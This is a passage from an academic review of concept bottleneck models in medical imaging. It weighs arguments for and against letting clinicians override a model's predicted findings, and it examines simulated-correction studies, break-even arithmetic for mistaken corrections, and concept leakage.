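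One argument against requiring concept-level control is that radiologists can notice a disagreement with the model without seeing its findings. If a radiologist reads the scan first and sees nothing suspicious, a score of 94 per cent gives her reason to look again, although the findings would show her where the disagreement lies. A finding that matches the image also may not reflect how the model reached it. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* distinguishes plausibility, which is agreement with what a clinician expects, from faithfulness, which is agreement with what the model computed. For example, a concept predictor could report the edge of a collapsed lung because it detected the chest drain used to treat it, and the finding might still match the image.

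In any case, this argument, like the demanding reading of Article 14, supports showing the findings, not editing them.

### The clinician knows things that the image does not show

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that courts and hospitals should use transparent models. Good decisions, she argues, combine a model's score with information the model lacks, and nobody can do this properly without knowing what the score already includes, which a black box hides. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial program used in American courts to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It does not consider how serious the current crime is, so judges have to add that themselves, and some may not know that it is missing.

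In radiology, the model may not know that a bright streak is a motion artefact, or that the patient had surgery at that spot last year. Concept override works well for the artefact because the radiologist can remove the false finding. It works badly for a surgical scar, whose margin may really be irregular. In that case, she needs to see that the model counted the margin as suspicious so that she can discount the score and write her own conclusion.

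One argument against requiring concept-level control is that nobody has tested most of the adjustments clinicians would make with it. Clinicians routinely allow for a patient's age or other illnesses, often without being able to say how, and equally qualified colleagues might allow for them differently. A correction helps if the clinician's judgment is more accurate than the model's output, but the fact that she made a correction isn't evidence that it is.

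Even some opponents of mandatory explanation favour letting users experiment. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, suggest that users could request results for varied inputs or add data. They point to growing evidence that people who can interact with an algorithm become more willing to accept its predictions, though this is a benefit only when the predictions are right.

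### Whoever answers for a diagnosis needs reasons

Borra and colleagues, in their 2026 review of cancer imaging, treat opacity as an ethical problem because clinicians cannot justify or contest recommendations they do not understand. The fuller argument is that a doctor who signs a diagnosis must answer for it by giving reasons that colleagues and patients can examine. The doctor therefore needs a model that supplies findings, such as "the mass has an irregular margin", because "the software gave 0.82" is not such a reason.

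Doctors often rely on authority rather than reasons. Babic and colleagues observe that many physicians know little about the trials behind a drug they prescribe, and that approval and scrutiny by other experts give them sufficient grounds to trust it. A radiologist could similarly defend her use of a black box by citing tests of its accuracy. But Babic and colleagues accept that interpretable systems generally make it easier to trace a mistake and establish who was responsible. They deny this only of after-the-fact explanations. Their argument shows that reasons may not be necessary, but it doesn't refute the claim that reasons are useful.

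An explanation that satisfies another doctor may not satisfy a patient. Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, argue that current concepts of explainability cannot accommodate patients' interests. A patient would need a doctor to translate a list such as "hypoechoic, taller than wide".

Concept override could increase or reduce clinicians' legal liability. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, radiologists remain professionally accountable for their judgements, but clinicians, hospitals and manufacturers may share liability for harm, depending on the jurisdiction. A log showing that a radiologist changed the model's finding from an irregular margin to a smooth one would protect her if the software was wrong, but count against her if the lump was cancer. A manufacturer might also argue that a clinician who left ten findings unedited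 had endorsed all ten. Rudin complains that companies profit from models without necessarily being accountable for individual predictions, and letting clinicians edit concepts could make that worse.

### An interpretable model needs no separate explanation

Rudin's best-known argument is that high-stakes decisions should not rest on explanations of black-box models, because an explanation model cannot match a black box perfectly. If it did, it could replace the black box. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time is wrong for one case in ten, and the user can't tell which. In her view, equally accurate interpretable models are usually available, so developers should build those instead.

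An explanation can reproduce a model's results while misdescribing how the model reached them. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only factors such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. For images, she shows two almost identical heatmaps of the same dog photograph, one giving the evidence that it is a husky and the other the evidence that it is a flute.

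She proposes a rule against deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would make companies report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Under the wording in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), the deployer would have to prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists, which would rule out nearly all black boxes in such decisions. This is very hard to prove, because a company could try every method it knows and still miss one that works. Neither the rule nor its weaker version requires concept override, so a decision tree that nobody can edit would satisfy both.

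For medical imaging, the weak point in Rudin's argument is the claim that equally accurate interpretable models are available. Her evidence comes mostly from tabular data. On records from one Florida county, three rules about age, sex and past offences were as accurate as COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending that uses more than 130 factors. In a project on New York's electricity grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. She accepts that deep learning performs much better on images, and claims only that developers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy.

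Recent reviews disagree about the trade-off between transparency and performance. Borra and colleagues consider it fundamental and say that transparent models often lack the capacity to handle imaging data. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* describes the trade-off as increasingly contested and states that there is a strong argument for preferring a model that is interpretable by design when its performance is comparable. This conditional preference falls well short of a ban on other models.

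Babic and colleagues go further than Borra's group and say that requiring interpretability would mean giving up deep learning altogether. This is an overstatement for concept bottlenecks, because the concept predictor is itself a deep network. That network also makes a bottleneck only partly transparent, since a doctor may be able to follow the step from "irregular margin" to "malignant" but not the step from pixels to "irregular margin". Rudin's argument therefore applies only to the diagnosis head, and only if the head is simple enough to read.

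### Tested accuracy may matter more than reasons

Some philosophers of medicine defend black-box diagnosis by pointing out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and that researchers are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. They argue that medicine rightly accepts treatments because trials show that they work, and that plausible explanations have often been wrong. Surgeons, for example, long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer returning, until trials disproved it. These philosophers conclude that choosing a less accurate model because its reasoning is readable means more missed cancers or needless tests, so regulators should require tested accuracy and leave interpretability optional.

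Babic and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about diagnosis. For a network that recognises more than 15 heart rhythm disorders, they think accuracy matters more than understanding. They make an exception for rationing, such as deciding who gets a scarce dialysis machine, where fairness may justify an interpretable model even if it is less accurate.

This objection applies to concept bottlenecks as much as to any other design, but only where the bottleneck is less accurate. The comparison with drugs is also open to doubt, because scans differ between hospitals in a way that tablets do not. Borra and colleagues cite a study of 5,478 prostate MRI examinations from 13 European centres, in which models trained on one manufacturer's scanners or one protocol lost an average of 0.05 in AUC when tested on others. A radiologist could not tell from a published accuracy figure that her own scanner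 was a problem, but she might notice a run of visibly wrong findings. The comparison also depends on somebody having run the trials. Babic and colleagues noted in 2021 that most AI devices had reached the American market by showing substantial equivalence to an existing product, usually without a clinical trial.

The accuracy that matters to a patient is the combined accuracy of the doctor and the software. A slightly less accurate model might lead to better decisions than a more accurate one if a doctor can more easily catch its mistakes. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) compares explaining a model's outputs after the fact, relying on its proven reliability, and designing it to be interpretable. He judges the last the most promising, because opacity can make it harder to ensure that a model works on new patients and that clinicians use it well.

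A well-known case from pneumonia prediction illustrates both sides. A neural network ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients, which was true because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. The researchers preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and change the weight for asthma. Critics answer that the network had correctly predicted deaths under normal care, and that the mistake was using it to judge who needed care most. Readable weights helped people spot the anomaly, but people still had to decide what the model was for before they could correct it.

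### Explanations of single cases can give false reassurance

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that clinicians want explanations to support decisions about individual patients, but current methods fail in ways that make those decisions worse. Until better methods exist, they advise rigorous validation, both on the developer's data and elsewhere, and warn against making explainability a condition of clinical use. Babic and colleagues add that after-the-fact explanations produce "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the model works, and that changing a few pixels can produce a very different explanation.

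Saliency maps have performed poorly in some tests. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* describes an experiment in which several methods produced similar heatmaps even after researchers had randomised what the network had learned. On mammograms, three methods scored between 0.30 and 0.41 on a measure of whether the map's peak falls inside the lesion experts had marked. Of 179 radiology studies that included explanations, only one formally measured their quality.

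The complaint about invented rationales does not apply to a plain concept bottleneck, because the head computes the diagnosis from the displayed values. Babic and colleagues say that interpretable models are not their main target. Overconfidence is still a concern, and the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* summarises Ghassemi's view as a warning that advice which seems transparent can make people too confident. If four of five listed findings are obviously right, a clinician may accept the fifth without checking it, and leakage adds to the risk.

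More recent authors treat the effect of explanations on clinicians as unsettled. *To explain or not to explain?* cites experimental evidence that explanations may make wrong predictions harder to recognise. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) cite a study in which how useful clinicians rated an explanation did not correlate with how much it influenced them. An editorial by Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, warns that a persuasive explanation may be little evidence that a prediction is reliable.

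Ghassemi would use explanations to audit models for flaws and bias. Editable concepts would help with this, because a hospital could count how often its radiologists reject each finding and report those rejected most often to the manufacturer.

### A fixed list of findings leaves things out

One objection to concept bottlenecks is that images may contain diagnostic information that no descriptor lexicon covers, and a plain bottleneck cannot use it. The objection does not apply to after-the-fact explanation, because the black-box model can still use the whole image.

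Rudin's general reply is that if a pattern is strong enough for a black box to exploit, an interpretable model might find it too. But in a concept bottleneck, somebody would first have to recognise the pattern, name it and label it. A side path avoids that work but gives the clinician less control.

Patrício, Teixeira and Neves (2025), in *A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust*, try to make the list of concepts easier to extend. Adding a concept to an ordinary concept bottleneck requires retraining. Their system uses one pretrained model to score findings in a skin image and a large language model to turn those findings into a diagnosis, so a developer can add a concept without retraining either model. It raised balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, by 1.5 to 8 per cent over a standard concept bottleneck, depending on the dataset.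 The researchers tested overrides with oracle corrections, not with clinicians.

Using a language model to get from concepts to a diagnosis adds flexibility, but the language model is itself a black box. A dermatologist can edit "atypical pigment network" but can't check how the edit leads to a new diagnosis. Rudin's objection to black-box models then applies to the step from concepts to diagnosis as well as the step from image to concepts.

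### Labelling and reviewing concepts take expert time

Concept labels are expensive, and Rudin accepts that interpretable models take more effort and expertise to build. She argues that in high-stakes work, an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model. Her argument covers the developer's work, which is done once, but not the time clinicians spend checking concepts for every patient.

The chance that a patient has at least one wrong concept value rises quickly with the length of the concept list. Suppose a model gets each concept wrong 5 per cent of the time and the errors are independent. With five concepts, as in TI-RADS, 23 per cent of patients would have at least one wrong value (1 − 0.95⁵). With the 48 concepts of SkinCon, 91 per cent would. Rudin uses a similar calculation against COMPAS, where a 1 per cent rate of typing errors would put a mistake in more than half of all forms.

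How much work this requirement adds depends on the specialty. A radiologist who already records TI-RADS features would lose little by checking values the software had filled in, and might save time. A dermatologist who had to check 48 findings would be taking on new work. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* notes that studies of tired radiologists link heavier mental demands to worse diagnosis, so requiring clinicians to review every concept could cause some of the errors it is meant to prevent.

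### Three claims that studies can test

Much of this dispute depends on what clinicians do when they have editable findings in front of them. Concept override, as distinct from merely displaying the findings, helps patients only if three claims are true:

1. Clinicians notice when a concept value is wrong.
2. Their corrections are right.
3. The diagnosis improves as a result.

Simulations with oracle corrections assume that clinicians fix every wrong concept value and leave the correct ones alone. Small departures from these assumptions can greatly reduce the benefit. Suppose 100 of 1,000 graded concept values are wrong. Clinicians notice 60 of the errors and enter the right value for 54, but they also change 45 (5%) of the 900 correct values. The number of wrong values falls only from 100 to 91, whereas oracle corrections would reduce it to zero.

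Correcting a model's concepts does not always improve its diagnosis, because the part of the model that predicts the diagnosis from those concepts sometimes does worse with corrected values. A clinician who spots a wrong finding can also reject the result without editing anything. A fair test would therefore compare the final diagnoses of clinicians who can edit the findings with those of clinicians who can only read them and reject the result.

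## Simulated corrections on medical image datasets

Most of the evidence for concept override comes from oracle corrections, in which a program replaces the model's predicted concepts with the dataset's concept labels. These experiments can show whether correcting the concepts improves the diagnosis, but not whether clinicians would make accurate corrections.

### The standard experiment

Researchers train a model, freeze it and run it on test images that have both concept labels and a diagnosis label. For each image, a program replaces the predicted concept values with the dataset's labels, one at a time, until none are left. The frozen diagnosis head recomputes the diagnosis after each replacement. The researchers then plot the diagnostic error against the number of values replaced, and the error falls if overrides work.

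Koh and colleagues ran this experiment on 36,369 knee X-rays, with ten concepts and a severity grade from 0 to 3. They measured error as root mean square error (RMSE), roughly the typical distance between the predicted grade and the true one. An ordinary network had an error of 0.441, and the best bottlenecks had an error of 0.418. Replacing two concept values lowered the bottlenecks' error to about 0.3.

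The program replaced the concepts in the same order for every patient, an order the researchers had worked out on separate validation images. It inserted the label whether or not the prediction was wrong, so two replacements don't necessarily mean two mistakes. Once it has replaced all ten values, the image no longer affects the result, and that end of the curve measures only how well the head turns a radiologist's findings into a grade.

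Most of the inserted values came from a single radiologist, while the target was a consensus grade. Koh and colleagues took this as a hint that one radiologist working with the model might outperform either alone, though they said this would need more careful human studies. The radiologist had graded the findings for the dataset, not in response to the model's mistakes, so the experiment doesn't show how the model's predictions might have influenced her.

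*Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, by Laguna and colleagues, turns the curve into a single quantity, which it calls intervenability:

intervenability = average of [L(ŷ, y) − L(ŷ′, y)]

Here L is the loss on the diagnosis, y is the true diagnosis, and ŷ and ŷ′ are the model's diagnoses before and after the override. A positive value means that overrides help on average. The formula does not require the new concept values to be correct, so researchers could apply it to human corrections, including mistaken ones.

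### When the findings and the diagnosis have the same source

The largest recent gain comes from a study of cancer imaging. In *Less Annotation, More Interpretation*, Ma and Gilhuijs (2026) trained concept bottleneck models on mammograms and chest CT scans, with concept labels for only 10 per cent of the training patients. A program then replaced only the wrong concept values with the dataset's labels. The AUC rose from 0.825 to 0.836 for breast masses, from 0.767 to 0.801 for breast calcifications and from 0.764 to 0.903 for lung nodules.

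The lung result is much less impressive given how the nodules were labelled. A nodule counted as malignant if the median of the radiologists' malignancy scores was above 3, and as benign if it was below 3. Six of the seven concepts, such as spiculation (a spiky edge) and a well-defined margin, also came from median radiologist scores, and the seventh was size. Each correction therefore gave the model the readers' description of the nodule, and the test measured whether the model's prediction then matched the same readers' suspicion of cancer. Radiologists who see a spiky edge will tend to give a high malignancy score. The gain of 0.139 is evidence that the model can reproduce the readers' reasoning, but only weak evidence that it can find cancer. Ma and Gilhuijs also excluded nodules with a median score of exactly 3, which are presumably the ones where a radiologist would most want help.

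Poor concept prediction might explain part of the gain, since a weak predictor leaves more errors for the program to correct. The average AUC for the concepts was only 0.642 for nodules. But concept accuracy can't explain all of it, because correction helped less for masses than for calcifications, even though the average AUC was lower for masses (0.741 versus 0.787).

The knee experiment has a similar dependency, because radiologists use the ten findings directly to assign the severity grade. This matters less if the aim is to reproduce the grade, since the grade is a summary of those findings. It matters more for chest X-rays, where both *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* and *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Raman and colleagues, 2023) predict the label "No Finding" and use the other 13 report labels as concepts. If every other finding is absent, "No Finding" largely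 follows, so a program that fills in all 13 nearly gives the model the answer.

*Interpretable and intervenable ultrasonography-based machine learning models for pediatric appendicitis* (Marcinkevičs, Reis Wolfertstetter and colleagues, 2023, *Medical Image Analysis*) uses concept bottlenecks to predict the diagnosis, management and severity of suspected appendicitis in children. The management label raises a related problem, because it presumably records what doctors decided to do. A correction that brings the model closer to that label makes the model better at predicting the doctors' decision, which may not have been the right one. This is a problem for a tool meant to reduce unnecessary operations, because some of the past decisions led to such operations.

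### A breast ultrasound model with outside cancer labels

The breast ultrasound experiment avoids this problem. *Learning a Clinically-Relevant Concept Bottleneck for Lesion Detection in Breast Ultrasound* (Bunnell, Glaser and colleagues, 2024) uses cancer labels from the Hawaiʻi Tumor Registry. A radiologist who did not know which women had cancer described the lesions in BI-RADS terms. The final dataset had 8,854 images from 994 women, 249 of whom had cancer. The model predicts five concepts: shape, orientation, margin, echo pattern and posterior features (changes in the image behind the lesion). Each concept is reduced to "suggests benign" or "suggests malignant".

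A program corrected mispredicted concepts in two ways. The minimal correction set the probability of the correct concept value to 0.51, and the maximal correction set it to 0.99. The table gives the AUC for cancer on the test images, counting detections that overlapped the marked lesion by at least half.

| Diagnosis head | No correction | Minimal (0.51) | Maximal (0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, concepts only | 0.863 | 0.885 | 0.839 |
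| Nonlinear, concepts only | 0.865 | 0.875 | 0.823 |
| Nonlinear, with a side path | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.851 |

The same correct information helped or harmed depending on the number used to represent it. Bunnell and colleagues suggest that the head had learned from the predictor's intermediate probabilities and performed poorly on values near 0 or 1. A minimal correction mostly removes false evidence. If the model gave a smooth margin a 0.9 chance of being suspicious, the program lowers that to 0.49, which is close to "don't know". But a radiologist who ticks "smooth margin" usually means that the margin is smooth. To get the benefit in the table, the software would have to record her firm opinion as 0.49 rather than 0.

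Because of the side path, minimal corrections had no benefit. Bunnell and colleagues infer that this head relies on the side path instead of the named findings. It must still make some use of the findings, because maximal corrections lowered its AUC.

The paper's abstract reports that correction raised the AUC from 0.876 to 0.885, but the results section gives 0.876 as the AUC of a separate network without concepts, under a stricter rule that required 75 per cent overlap. Under that rule, minimal corrections raised the linear concept model's AUC from 0.861 to 0.885. The like-for-like gain is 0.022 or 0.024, more than the abstract implies, but it applies only to the weak form of correction. The test set included only 50 women with cancer, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals before and after correction overlap (0.833 to 0.892 and 0.857 to 0.912). Because both figures come from the same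 images, overlapping intervals don't rule out a real improvement.

The program's corrections came from the same radiologist whose descriptions had trained the model, and a different radiologist would have made different corrections. A second radiologist read 900 of the images, and the researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.730 for margin but only 0.309 for posterior features. Bunnell and colleagues had also removed 172 images in which the first radiologist was unsure where the lesion was or how to describe it. Those images would be among the hardest to correct in a clinic.

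### Corrections that point to a place in the image

*Interactive Medical Image Analysis with Concept-based Similarity Reasoning* (Huy, Tran and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that lets clinicians correct which parts of an image it uses, as well as its concepts. For each concept, the model stores example patches from training images. It compares every patch of a new X-ray with these examples, scores each example by its best match, and computes the diagnosis from the scores.

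A user can reject a concept, which sets all its scores to zero. The researchers didn't let users add a finding that the model missed, because they thought choosing a suitable score for every stored example would be too much work. Users can also draw boxes on the image, which mark areas to look at or ignore but don't name a finding. Matches inside a "look here" box count in full, those inside an "ignore this" box don't count, and in the experiment the model multiplied matches everywhere else by 0.2.

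Most of the corrections in this experiment came from only two human participants, a medical student and someone without medical training. The researchers asked for input on a tuberculosis X-ray dataset when the probabilities of the model's top two diagnoses differed by less than 0.3. They measured performance with the macro F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each diagnosis and averages the results across diagnoses.

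Without corrections, the score was 94.4. It rose to 94.5 with the untrained person's boxes, 94.7 with the student's boxes and 94.9 with perfect boxes taken from the dataset. The student's concept rejections gave the highest score, 95.1, and adding the student's boxes to them lowered it to 94.9. The order is plausible, but Huy and colleagues give no error ranges for these figures. The model had little room to improve, and a difference of a few tenths of a point from one student could easily be chance.

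In the same paper, a doctor reviewed the model's 1,400 stored examples and discarded 14 that did not really show the finding. The F1 score fell slightly, from 94.4 to 94.0. But in tuberculosis cases, the spot that matched most strongly fell inside the area marked by experts 79.5 per cent of the time, up from 60.9 per cent. Huy and colleagues suspect that the original model owed some of its accuracy to shortcuts. If so, the doctor improved the model's reasons but lowered its test score, and her work would have appeared harmful on a standard correction curve.

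### Which concept to correct first

A busy clinician will not check every finding, so the order in which she corrects them affects how much her corrections help in the time she has. Researchers use the term "policy" for a rule that chooses the next concept to correct. The simplest policies use a random order or a fixed one, as Koh and colleagues did for knee images.

Other policies choose which concepts to correct for each patient. One starts with the concept the model is least sure about, which for a yes-or-no finding is the one with a probability closest to 0.5. In *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, this policy raised performance faster than random choice on animal photographs, with a program supplying the correct concept values. Skirzyński and colleagues choose the concepts whose values would most change the model's output.

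A policy that selects the most uncertain concept for the clinician to check can make a different choice from one that selects the concept with the largest effect on the score. Suppose a thyroid model gives similar probabilities to "hypoechoic" and "very hypoechoic", which differ by one TI-RADS point, and a fairly high probability that the nodule is taller than wide, which is worth three. The policy based on uncertainty selects echogenicity, while the policy based on the score may well select shape. If the model is confident but wrong about the margin, the policy based on uncertainty will not select the margin until late.

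Collins and colleagues estimate how much a good policy could achieve by using one they call Skyline, which always picks the correction that will most improve the result. This requires knowing in advance how each correction will turn out, so Skyline serves as an upper limit and no hospital could use it. In all of these simulations, software picks the concept to correct. A radiologist looking at a list of findings might instead start with whichever looks most obviously wrong, and the published curves don't measure how well that works.

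### Preparing a model for corrections

A model can be accurate on its own and still respond badly to corrections, so testing only its uncorrected accuracy can miss the problem. When Koh and colleagues gave concept accuracy very little weight in joint training (λ = 0.01), correcting the knee findings slightly increased the error. When they replaced the three-layer head with a linear one, the models were about as accurate as before, but corrections helped them less.

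Skirzyński and colleagues found a less obvious version of this in an artificial task where models classify pictures of invented robots by their body parts. The researchers barred the head from counting knees as evidence against one robot type. This seemed reasonable because both types can have knees and the model could hardly detect them, and it made the uncorrected model more accurate. But it also made corrections less useful, because knees were the concept that most often needed correcting. Correcting every concept raised the restricted model's accuracy by only 1 to 2 percentage points, compared with about 8 for the unrestricted model. Developers of medical models sometimes restrict heads in the same way to make the weights match clinical expectations.

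Developers can also train for corrections directly, as they do with concept embedding models. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* goes further and adds overrides to an ordinary network that has no concept layer at all. The method needs only a small set of images with concept labels, and an override takes three steps:

1. The developer picks a layer inside the network and trains a probe, q, a small model that estimates the concepts from that layer's activations, z.
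2. When a clinician enters concept values c′, the software searches for new activations z′ that minimise λ·Lc(q(z′), c′) + d(z, z′). The first term rewards activations from which the probe reads the clinician's values, and the second, a distance, keeps them close to the originals.
3. The rest of the network computes a new diagnosis from z′.

On chest X-rays from the MIMIC-CXR dataset, where a program supplied the correct values, these steps did not help a network that had not been fine-tuned. The researchers suggest that it may not have relied much on the listed findings. They then fine-tuned it by making overrides on the small labelled set and retraining the later layers to reach the right diagnosis from the edited activations. After that, corrections visibly improved its performance, and it outperformed a standard concept bottleneck both with corrections and before any were made, when its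 AUC was 0.808 against 0.765. Post-hoc bottlenecks either did not improve or got worse when corrected on these images.

The drawback is that the link between what the clinician reads and what the network does is weaker than in a plain bottleneck. The network computes its first diagnosis from the activations, and the probe estimates which findings those activations contain. A clinician could therefore correct a finding that played no part in the original diagnosis.

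Laguna and colleagues also argue that a specialist may have reason to correct a model's findings rather than simply reject its output, because the relationship between findings and diagnosis may be complicated and the specialist may not know it. This is persuasive for tasks like identifying the species in Koh and colleagues' bird photographs, where most people can see the colour of a wing but can't name the bird, but less so for radiologists, whose training consists largely of learning what findings imply.

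### Uncertain and mistaken corrections

Collins and colleagues did not assume that the person making corrections is always certain, and let the user enter a probability instead. A radiologist who is unsure whether a lesion is present might enter 0.6. In their chest X-ray simulation, a program made the correct values less certain by a set amount before inserting them. Even a little uncertainty greatly reduced the benefit of corrections for models trained only on definite labels. Training on uncertain labels restored some of that benefit, but too much uncertainty in the training data did harm.

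They then studied how people express doubt, using an existing dataset of bird photographs that recorded whether annotators were "guessing", "probably" right or "definitely" right. The effect of a correction depended, sometimes dramatically, on the probability the researchers substituted for "probably". It also depended on how they distributed the remaining doubt. Someone who says that a beak is probably dagger-shaped may be unsure only whether it is pointed, and quite sure that it isn't round. Spreading the doubt over every possible shape made the correction much less useful. The same would presumably apply to a radiologist who has ruled out a smooth margin and is choosing between an irregular and a lobulated one.

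Collins and colleagues also recruited 89 people online, each of whom gave probabilities for all 28 groups of features on two birds. On average, they set small probabilities too low and large ones too high. Concept embedding models handled their answers poorly, and some answers turned a correct classification into a wrong one. The figures can't be carried over to radiologists, because the participants were crowd workers looking at birds and the researchers deliberately included many images that the models had got wrong. The experiment does show that these models handle people's real uncertainty less well than simulated uncertainty.

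Experts can also be certain of a correction that is wrong. In the robot task of Skirzyński and colleagues, a standard bottleneck was right about 84.5 per cent of robots without corrections, and an ordinary network about 88 per cent. Perfect corrections to every uncertain concept raised the bottleneck's accuracy to 92.0 per cent. The researchers then simulated an expert who is right about each concept 80 per cent of the time. Accuracy rose to 88.6 per cent with one correction allowed per robot, but only to 86.6 per cent with three and 86.0 per cent with all of them.

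The likely reason is that the first correction is made to the concept that matters most, while later ones increasingly replace values that were already right. An expert who is wrong 20 per cent of the time brings that error rate to every concept she answers, however accurate the model was.

The benefit of corrections also depends on which concepts the corrector gets wrong. A language model that looked at the robot images was right about as often as the simulated expert, roughly 80 per cent of the time. But across two lists of concepts, its corrections achieved only 11 per cent of the gain from perfect ones, compared with 42 per cent for the expert, because its mistakes were concentrated on the knees, the concept that most needed correcting. Something similar could happen with breast ultrasound, where Bunnell and colleagues' model was worst at posterior features (AUC 0.616), the concept on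 which the two radiologists also agreed least.

### How many good values can a clinician afford to spoil?

A formula shows when mistaken corrections start to do net harm. The numbers here are illustrative and don't come from a study. Let e be the share of concept values that are wrong, f the share of those that the clinician fixes, and s the share of correct values that she spoils. The error rate after her corrections is:

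e′ = e(1 − f) + (1 − e)s

Suppose a model gets 9 per cent of concept values wrong, and a clinician fixes 60 per cent of those errors but spoils 5 per cent of the correct values. Her changes remove 5.4 percentage points of error (0.09 × 0.60) but add 4.55 (0.91 × 0.05), so the error rate falls only from 9 to 8.15 per cent. If she spoils 6 per cent, she adds 5.46 points, and the concepts end up slightly less accurate than if she had left them alone.

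She breaks even when s = ef/(1 − e), which here is 5.9 per cent. The table gives the break-even point for other models, assuming she still fixes 60 per cent of the errors.

| Concept values wrong before correction | Correct values she can spoil before doing net harm |
|---|---|
| 3% | 1.9% |
| 5% | 3.2% |
| 9% | 5.9% |
| 20% | 15.0% |

The better the concept predictor, the more careful the clinician has to be, because nearly everything she might change is already right.

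The calculation treats all concepts as equally important, but some affect the diagnosis more than others. If a clinician corrects three findings that barely affect the score and introduces an error in one that decides it, the diagnosis can get worse even though more concepts are now correct. Even a correct override can worsen the diagnosis if the head relied on something other than the named finding.

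A good policy for choosing which concepts to ask about makes it easier for a clinician to break even. If the software asked only about doubtful values, and 30 per cent of those were wrong, the same clinician could wrongly change up to 26 per cent of the correct values she was asked about before doing net harm.

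## Whether the concepts mean what their names say

Correctly overriding a concept such as "irregular margin" helps only if the model's number for that concept rises and falls with the irregularity of the margin, and the diagnosis head uses that number much as a clinician would. A model can fail either condition and still diagnose accurately, so developers need a separate test for each.

### How a correct override can mislead a model

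In an invented example, a breast ultrasound model assesses 100 malignant and 100 benign lesions, all with irregular margins. The concept predictor gives "irregular margin" a value of 0.9 for each malignant lesion and 0.6 for each benign one. Both values mean "probably irregular", which is correct for all 200 lesions. But a head that learns from these values can also separate the two groups by treating anything above 0.75 as cancer. In this example, the head computes the probability of cancer as σ(20(ĉ − 0.75)), where ĉ is the predicted concept value and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

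| Lesion | True margin | Predicted value | Probability of cancer | Probability after an override to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant | irregular | 0.9 | 95% | 99% |
| Benign | irregular | 0.6 | 5% | 99% |

A radiologist opens one of the benign cases, sees that the margin is irregular, and raises the model's value for it from 0.6 to 1. She is right about the margin, but the predicted probability of cancer rises from 5 to 99 per cent. If she corrected all 200 lesions this way, the model's accuracy on them would fall from 100 to 50 per cent.

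The gap between 0.6 and 0.9 is leakage, because it gives the head information about cancer and not about whether the margin is irregular. Some of the gap could reflect a real difference in the margins. Perhaps the benign lesions score 0.6 because their irregularities are milder, which a yes-or-no label can't express, but the override does the same damage in either case.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that a model's value for a concept can predict that concept well and still contain a lot of other information, because the usual training loss rewards accurate prediction without penalising extra information.

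### Detecting and reducing leakage

Researchers described the problem within about a year of the paper by Koh and colleagues. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues traced several failures to the flexibility of soft concept values, and warned that yes-or-no values might leak too. For example, if the invented model gave the benign lesions 0.4 instead of 0.6, rounding would turn them into "not irregular", and this systematic mistake would leak the diagnosis. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu and colleagues reported that the concepts often matched nothing meaningful in the image. Havasi and colleagues proposed hard bottlenecks as a fix in 2022.

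*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) gives the clearest early demonstration that concept values can carry information beyond what their names describe. It uses artificial data whose concept labels are designed to be unrelated to the answer, so a model that used only the named concepts should do no better than guessing. A model with a soft bottleneck was still highly accurate, but rounding its concept values to yes or no reduced accuracy to about 50 per cent.

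Later papers measure leakage in bits, using mutual information. I(A; B) is the average amount that knowing A tells you about B. According to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, concept i has task leakage if

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

where Ĉᵢ is the predicted value, Cᵢ the true one and Y the diagnosis. Every lesion in the invented example has the same true margin, so the true value tells you nothing about cancer (0 bits), while the predicted value settles the question (1 bit). A value can also carry information about a different finding, for instance if the number for "irregular margin" gives away the lesion's orientation. Researchers call this inter-concept leakage.

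Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, propose measures for both kinds of leakage. Nobody can compute these quantities directly from a finite set of images. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, estimated them by training extra classifiers and found that the choice of classifier affects how stable the estimate is. They validated their measure on synthetic data and left real datasets to future work.

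Skirzyński and colleagues use a simpler test that needs no clinician or new labels. They round the model's own score for each finding to 0 or 1, so 0.9 becomes 1 and 0.2 becomes 0. No finding switches between present and absent, so a model that uses only the named findings should lose little accuracy. In their robot task, rounding made models with automatically labelled concepts less accurate, by about as much as when a program inserted the true values. For example, inserting true values for every uncertain concept cut the accuracy of a standard bottleneck with such labels from 71.9 to 53.6 per cent. The same drop appeared on two real datasets.

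Accuracy could also drop in this test because the head handles values of exactly 0 and 1 badly, as the breast ultrasound model of Bunnell and colleagues seemed to. A developer could check whether this is the cause by retraining the head on rounded values. If accuracy recovers, the head only needed training on such values. If it stays low, the missing information was probably in the fractions.

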